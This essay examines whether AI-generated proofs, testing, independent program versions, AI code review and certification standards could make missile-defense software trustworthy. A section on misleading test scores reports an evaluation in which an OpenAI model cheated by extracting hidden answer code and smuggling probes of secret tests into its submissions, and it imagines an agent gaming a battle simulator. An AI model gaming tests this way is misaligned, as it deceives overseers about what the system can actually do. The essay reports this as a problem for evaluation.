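De Millo and his co-authors thought in 1979 that a 20,000-line proof would be worthless because nobody would read it. AI systems now write much longer ones. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* says that dozens of copies of Claude turned the theorem's proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Anthropic adds that the result rests on three standard axioms and that the company used two independent checkers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, about 17 million lines long, that he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times reports that the organization behind Lean ran the proof through the checker and had "full confidence" in it.

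OpenAI published a much broader collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, on 6 October 2026. An unreleased model produced them all, having worked on about 4,000 problems. The average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs but warned that some results without Lean versions could contain errors.

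The warning was justified. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. A proof checker catches sign errors that make a step false, so the episode is a good argument for checking everything by machine.

These results show that AI can write very long proofs, but mathematics is an easier setting than software in some important ways. People agreed centuries ago on what Fermat's Last Theorem says, whereas they have no comparable agreement about what most programs should do, and programs also have to run on real computers.

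### The proof about Signal

The largest AI-written proof about a real program is probably one that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026. The proof is about libsignal, the encryption library of the messaging app Signal. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human researchers and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and experts reviewed every specification. AI agents then wrote the proofs and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to recheck. The work took four weeks.

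Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* explains that the proof has two main parts. About 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with the mathematics of the protocol, and another 5.3 million show that the compiled program, instruction by instruction, does what the protocol requires. Because the agents worked on the compiled program, people have to trust a description of the processor rather than the compiler.

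Libnanews' *Signal* puts the machine description and specifications together at about 26,000 lines, or one for every 250 lines of proof. This is a lot to read carefully, but a team of experts could do it. The proof also assumes that the basic cryptographic operations work, and it does not cover the whole app or every phone.

The researchers tested their specifications by putting two old bugs back into a copy of the code. The system proved that both versions were insecure. This is useful evidence, because the buggy code might have met a specification that was too weak.

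Other projects suggest that such proofs now take much less time and money. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported the verified compiler CompCert to Lean in six weeks. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that agents proved about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic programs, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of code. At five dollars a line, proofs for 10 million lines would cost $50 million, whereas at seL4's rate they would take about 23,000 person-years.

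That estimate is probably too low for missile defense. Cryptographic routines are short, and published standards specify exactly what they must compute, whereas the parts of a battle management system would depend on each other in complicated ways. People also still contribute to the harder proofs. Lean (2026) reports that the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to help verify a safety check in the programming language Move, in 39,000 lines of Lean. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. But even if the true cost were a hundred times the estimate, it would be $5 billion, less than a sixth of what SDIO hoped to spend over six years.

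### When a proof succeeds but the program is useless

A routine that never fires an interceptor can satisfy a specification that only limits how many it fires. AI makes this old problem more pressing, because a model searching for a proof that will be accepted may find the easiest program the specification allows.

Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification says only that the result must not be negative, a valid proof can show that a program that always returns 0 meets it, even though the program gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

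They also tested a published method for producing verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7 to write ten programs for each of 164 small programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had not proved that their answers were right. It had proved only more basic things, such as that the programs would eventually stop.

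The method called for test cases rather than postconditions. Dafny assumes that the test cases hold when it checks the proof, and tests them only when the program runs. The 94.7% is not a failure rate, since the programs may well have been good, but it shows that a figure for "verified" programs means little until someone checks what was proved.

A specification can assume away the difficulty of a problem, and treating the tests as true is a mild case of this. If a specification for missile defense has the precondition that every decoy cools quickly, a model might prove that the program never mistakes a decoy for a warhead, but the proof would not cover a decoy with a heater. Contradictory preconditions are even worse, because every program meets a specification whose preconditions can never all be true, such as one that applies only when the defense has more than ten interceptors and fewer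 than five.

The danger is greatest when the same model writes both the specification and the code. Asked to specify the weapon assignment, a model might write that each weapon in turn must go to the target where it adds most, which describes the faulty method instead of the goal. A program that wastes the second type of weapon then meets the specification, and the checker accepts the proof. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues' end-to-end test requires a proof that the code meets the human-checked specification, not the one the model wrote.

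Two studies give a rough idea of how often AI-written specifications go wrong:

| Study | What the researchers checked | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Specifications of a sample of programs that the checker had accepted | About 9% too weak, another 15% badly translated from another language |
| Vempaty and colleagues | Rust programs whose proofs referred to a separate specification | 11.5% and 14.8% failed hidden tests, on two benchmarks |

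Some of the weak specifications in the first study came from people, and a failed test in the second could result from a mistake in the test or in the translation to Rust. Still, the figures suggest that when no expert has reviewed each specification, about a tenth to a quarter of small "verified" programs have a flawed one.

Engineers can reduce the problem by testing whether a postcondition rejects wrong answers. VeriContest does this by turning the postcondition into a small program and running it on such answers. The postcondition "assign at most five interceptors" would fail this check because it would accept the output of a routine that assigned none to three targets. The method only works for wrong answers that somebody has thought of, so it is more useful for counting interceptors than for identifying unfamiliar decoys.

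People can also concentrate on reading the statements that AI has proved. De Moura (2026), Lean's creator, reports in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* that ten agents built a small programming language in a weekend and proved 52 theorems about it. The work took about 7,400 lines of Lean, none of which he wrote. Reading the 52 statements and the definitions they use is much easier than reading all the proofs. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) likewise concludes that designing specifications becomes a central part of the engineer's work.

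### Guarantees about a hostile world

Kleppmann does not expect AI to make software free of bugs. He accepts that people will still need expertise to write specifications and to know whether they have proved the properties they care about. But he thinks that writing a specification is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand, and that the risk of AI losing something when it translates between English and formal language is "manageable". For ordinary software he is probably right, since users can report what the specification left out and agents can prove the corrected program again.

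Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded a verification company, is also optimistic. He told Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, that the methods behind the recent results in mathematics can be applied to software. Metz adds that software is much messier than mathematics and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose extending proofs from programs to the physical world. An AI system would come with a mathematical model of its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the system keeps to the specification in the modeled world. The model can give ranges or probabilities where it can't predict exactly, and the proof can cover all of them.

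The main objection, which Smith made in 1985, is that nobody can describe the physical world well enough. Writing proofs faster does not close the gap between a model and the world.

The objection is too strong if it means that people can never prove anything useful about an environment they do not control. Signal's users also face an enemy. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker can read, change, delay or delete any message on the network, so they do not have to predict what the attacker will do. They only have to assume that the attacker can't do certain things, such as break the basic cryptographic operations, and many experts have spent years trying to disprove those assumptions.

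SDI's designers could have treated some of their problems this way. Agents might now prove that no battle station will accept a forged order to fire, whatever messages the enemy sends. They might also rule out timing errors like the one that brought down AT&T's network in 1990. Such proofs would have removed many of the ordinary programming errors that worried Parnas, but in 1985 they were far out of reach for such a large system.

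A guarantee that orders will arrive is weaker, because the enemy can destroy the links. Engineers could prove that the software delivers every order within a second as long as at least one route survives, but the guarantee would not apply if the enemy destroyed every route.

The problem is much worse when the program must tell warheads from decoys. If the enemy puts each of its 100 warheads in a balloon and adds 900 empty balloons that look the same to every sensor, any program receives the same measurements for both kinds of balloon and has no basis for treating them differently. The statement "the defense fires at every warhead and at no decoy" is then false for every program, so no AI system can prove it.

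A proof can still establish a weaker guarantee about the average number of warheads destroyed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 objects are warheads, and the defense has 200 interceptors that never miss. If it picks its targets at random, it will destroy 20 warheads on average. If it follows a fixed rule that the enemy knows, it may destroy none, because the enemy can put all the warheads among the 800 objects that the rule leaves alone.

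To guarantee more, the designers have to assume a limit on the number of decoys. With only 100 empty balloons, the same 200 interceptors could destroy every warhead. A missile can lift only so much weight, so a proof could cover every set of decoys up to that weight. But balloons are light, and the planners of the 1980s already expected hundreds of thousands of decoys. SDIO might therefore learn from the proof, before a war, that it needed hundreds of thousands of interceptors.

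## Tests, independent versions and certification

Even with proofs about its code, SDI would have needed evidence that the whole defense would work in a battle. Engineers usually get such evidence by running a system many times and counting the failures. They may also compare several independently written versions of a program, or follow a certification standard for developing and checking it. AI reduces the effort needed for much of this work, but it also makes some of the evidence easier to misread.

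### How many trials would be enough

Suppose a defense has a probability p of failing in any one battle, where "failing" might mean letting more than ten warheads through. If trials are independent of each other, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below some limit, engineers need so many successful trials that a system at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The number is

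n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole trial.

| Failure chance per battle, at most | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Nobody could stage 299 live attacks with thousands of missiles each, but simulating that many is feasible. If each simulated battle lasted half an hour, one computer could finish 299 in just over six days and 2,995 in about two months.

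Certifying an aircraft takes much stronger evidence. Aviation authorities generally want a catastrophic failure to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. SDI might have accepted a 1% chance of failure in a single battle, so the number of trials was not its main difficulty.

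The formula is easy to misuse, though. If one trial fails, engineers need 473 trials instead of 299 to make the same claim. If they then repair the fault, they have a different program and have to start counting again.

Coding agents make this mistake more tempting because they can keep producing new versions until one passes. Suppose an agent writes 50 versions that each fail in 1% of battles, and each version faces its own 299 trials. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing all 299, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 92%. Engineers who saw only the successful version would have far too much confidence in it.

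### Whether the trials resemble the battle

The formula also requires the trials to be a random sample of the battles the defense might face. But the enemy chooses the battle, and has good reason to choose one that the defenders did not rehearse.

Suppose engineers have shown that the defense fails in at most 1% of battles like the simulated ones. They guess that there is a 20% chance that the enemy will do something the simulation leaves out, and that the defense would then fail half the time. The overall chance of failure could be as high as

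0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108

or 10.8%. Ten times as many trials could reduce the 1% to 0.1%, but the total would fall only to 10.1%. Almost all the risk comes from the two guesses, which more runs of the same simulation cannot improve.

McCarthy wanted simulated battles that were harsher than a real one, and AI could help produce them. Agents could write thousands of attack scenarios and search for the ones that defeat the defense, such as a certain mix of decoys combined with the loss of two particular satellites. This would find faults better than running random battles. But the scenarios would no longer be a random sample, so engineers could not use the results in the formula.

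AI is much less certain to think of what the enemy has thought of. A language model that learned about decoys from published writing would probably suggest many that experts already know. Even if it proposed a new one, someone would have to work out from physics or a flight test how the decoy would look to an infrared sensor or a radar. A model that wrote both the simulation and the battle management software could also build the same wrong guess about decoys into both, like an agent that writes its own tests. AI-generated simulations could reduce the 20% in the example, but engineers would have no good way to measure by how much.

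### Misleading test scores

Software companies can test coding agents on real problems with known solutions, but their tests have still misled them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects. An agent reads a description of a problem and changes the program to solve it, without seeing the tests used to check its solution. AI companies used the set widely until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that they stop.

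OpenAI had asked experienced engineers to examine 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests rejected correct solutions. One accepted only programs with a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description. Other tests checked for repairs that were not part of the description.

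Such flaws make agents look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found that all the leading models it checked had been trained on some of the problems or solutions, which makes them look better. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on training data about an option from the program's release notes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

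OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It retracted the recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published by OpenAI, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass. For a weapon, this flaw is more dangerous than an overly strict test, which only wastes work, because it lets a fault into service. Human reviewers gave lax tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review done mostly by AI agents. The agents may have been worse at noticing this flaw than any other.

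An agent may also exploit a test. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

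| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for testing whether the model can do the work as instructed. But that works only if someone detects the cheating.

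A battle simulator could have similar weaknesses. Suppose it creates the warheads before the decoys and numbers all the objects in that order. An agent trying to improve the defense's score might find that firing at the lowest numbers works very well. Its program would pass all 299 trials without being able to tell a warhead from a decoy. The agent would not have to intend to cheat, because trial and error favors anything that raises the score. Engineers could shuffle the numbers and keep the final trials on computers that the agent cannot reach, but some other clue might remain in the simulated data.

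### Independent versions that fail together

Another way to gain confidence is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions together and uses the majority result. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million, but only if their failures are independent.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption on a problem much like a small piece of SDI. Their paper appeared in a journal in January 1986, about six months after Parnas resigned. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. They could consult books but not each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and was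 then run on a million more. The researchers compared its answers with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests.

Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the versions had failed independently. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance. In two of the tests, eight versions failed together.

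The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, forming an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of the problem were probably harder than others and so led to more errors. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

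Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment covered one problem and programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. They concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the method objected to the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Later work by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent shared failures.

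The researchers estimated that their million tests equaled about 20 years of use, if something unusual happened every ten minutes. An attack with 300,000 warheads and decoys could produce about six years' worth of unusual events in half an hour. A fault that seemed extremely rare in peacetime might therefore appear many times during the battle.

Coding agents make extra versions cheap, which removes one of the main objections to the method. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 23 language models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million tests that followed, a better record than the students'. But two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

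The most common fault was a mistake in geometry. The program has to check whether three radar echoes fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. That circle is often larger than the smallest one that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05. A program with the fault would wrongly report that these points do not fit in a circle of radius 2. Versions written by different agents in different languages had this fault and failed on exactly the same inputs.

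Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three versions and found that the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. They regard this as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. But one version, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for more than half of the single-version average, and voting easily corrects a fault that only one version has. About 68% of the groups never failed. The rest failed an average of about 416 times each, nearly as often as a typical faulty version, because voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three versions share.

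Choosing a good version would have worked better than voting in this case, since more than half of the versions had no failures. But the researchers could identify those versions only because they had a reference program that gave the right answers. SDI would have had no such program for unfamiliar decoys.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered more problems, 224 in all, but they were contest exercises, and most of the 12 models tested were small or older. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The programs' failures also overlapped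 more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size allowed, and an attacker could try to create such inputs.

Researchers disagree about whether models' mistakes will become more independent as the models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study had more distinctive failures. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answers, even when the models came from different companies. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

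A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. These results are not about code, so they are weaker evidence about battle software than the programming experiments.

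For SDI, independent versions would have been most useful for problems with known answers, such as calculating a missile's path, and least useful for identifying decoys. If every team worked from a specification stating that decoys cool quickly, all the versions could give the same wrong answer, and their agreement would look like good evidence that it was right.

### AI as a reviewer

Companies increasingly have AI review the code that AI writes, but the reviewer may share the writer's mistakes.

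Models vary widely in how well they catch their own errors. Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, asked 11 models to convert short programs from Python 2 to Python 3. Some expressions work differently in the two versions. For example, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3. In 262 cases, the models silently changed the behavior of programs designed to contain such differences. When asked to check their work, they approved 31.7% of these changes. Five models approved none of their own errors, but one approved all of its own. In one case, that model correctly described the difference in division and then concluded that the program's behavior had not changed. Many of the models were old, and other models might do better, but because the results varied so much, engineers would have to measure each reviewer separately.

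In *Broken by Default* (2026), models recognized flaws in 70 of 89 programs they had written with provable security flaws. This detection rate is useful, since the models had failed to avoid the same flaws while writing the code. But the 19 programs they missed would be a serious problem in software that has to be right the first time.

A different AI model may notice different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by one AI model, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song worked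 alone and acknowledges gaps in the records, so the exact figures are uncertain.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models reviewing code often judge that correct code fails its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. In a program with millions of lines, people would have to examine many false reports or let an AI agent change code that was already correct.

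*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that coding agents are making human inspection unnecessary. It concedes that a model may miss the kinds of faults it tends to produce, and proposes that several agents, perhaps based on different models, must agree before a change is approved. This could be reasonable for software that companies can repair in service. For SDI, it would depend on the agents making independent errors, and the programming experiments did not find that kind of independence.

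### Certifying AI-written code

Certification gives engineers and regulators an agreed way to decide when they have checked enough. In civil aviation the main standard for software is DO-178C, which the American organization RTCA published in 2011. It divides software into five levels according to the worst effect a failure could have:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What tests must exercise |
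|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition's separate effect on each decision |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set coverage of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program fires only if an object is a warhead, a weapon is free and a commander has given permission. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to meet the Level A requirement. In one test all three conditions are true, and in each of the others a different condition is false. If the program fires in the first test but not in the other three, the testers have shown that each condition matters.

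Such tests show how thoroughly people have exercised the code, not whether it is right when it classifies an object as a warhead. DO-178C also requires developers to trace the code back to the requirements and, at the higher levels, to have someone other than the author do much of the checking. It does not give software a numerical failure rate. Meeting its objectives is evidence of careful work, and people trust that evidence partly because aircraft makers can also fly the aircraft, watch them in service and investigate accidents.

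DO-178C does not require a person to write the code. But if a tool replaces a required step and nobody checks its output, the developer has to qualify the tool. The strictest requirements apply to tools that could put an error into the aircraft's software. If a tool generates Level A code that nobody checks, it has to meet the highest of five qualification levels, which demands about as much rigor as the Level A software itself.

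SCADE's makers could qualify their code generator, but nobody could realistically qualify a language model, because it has no complete specification. An aircraft maker that used a language model would have to verify the code it wrote as if a person had written it. AI would still save time in writing the code and drafting tests, but not in most of the work of showing that the code is acceptable.

An AI reviewer also needs qualification as a tool if it replaces a required review and nobody checks its conclusions. The level is usually lower because the reviewer can only miss errors, not add them. DO-178C generally treats independent versions as extra protection for software that has already met its objectives, not as a substitute for meeting them, because people usually cannot measure how different the versions are.

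Industrial control systems follow similar principles under IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, or safety that depends on equipment working correctly. The standard puts tools that contribute to the running program, such as compilers, in its most demanding class of support tools. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes AI used during development from AI inside the finished system. A factory could therefore use AI to write a controller that contains no AI, and engineers could check it as ordinary code.

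### Certifying learned components and weapons

These methods suit learned components less well. The code that runs a neural network is mostly a few loops of multiplication and addition, so a handful of tests can exercise every line. But the network's decisions depend on its parameters, which developers cannot trace to requirements one by one. A network could therefore meet the coverage rule and still mistake every heated balloon for a warhead.

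Regulators have therefore been developing separate guidance. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. The American Federal Aviation Administration published a plan that year, which distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn in service. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers the safety of AI components in cars.

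The European approach is reasonable for a camera that looks for runways, because developers can photograph runways in rain, fog and darkness. It would be much harder to apply to missile defense, because the enemy chooses the decoys.

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, grades software by how much control it has and how much harm it could cause. Software that controls a potentially catastrophic function without time for a person to intervene needs the most rigorous treatment, including analysis of its requirements, design and code as well as detailed safety testing. The standard applies equally whether a programmer or an AI agent wrote the code.

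The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapon systems, including those that use AI. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and realistic tests to show that a weapon will work as expected against adaptive enemies who use feasible countermeasures. Such testing is close to what Parnas thought SDI could never have. Trials against an independent team's secret decoys, like those suggested earlier for Golden Dome, would meet part of the requirement.
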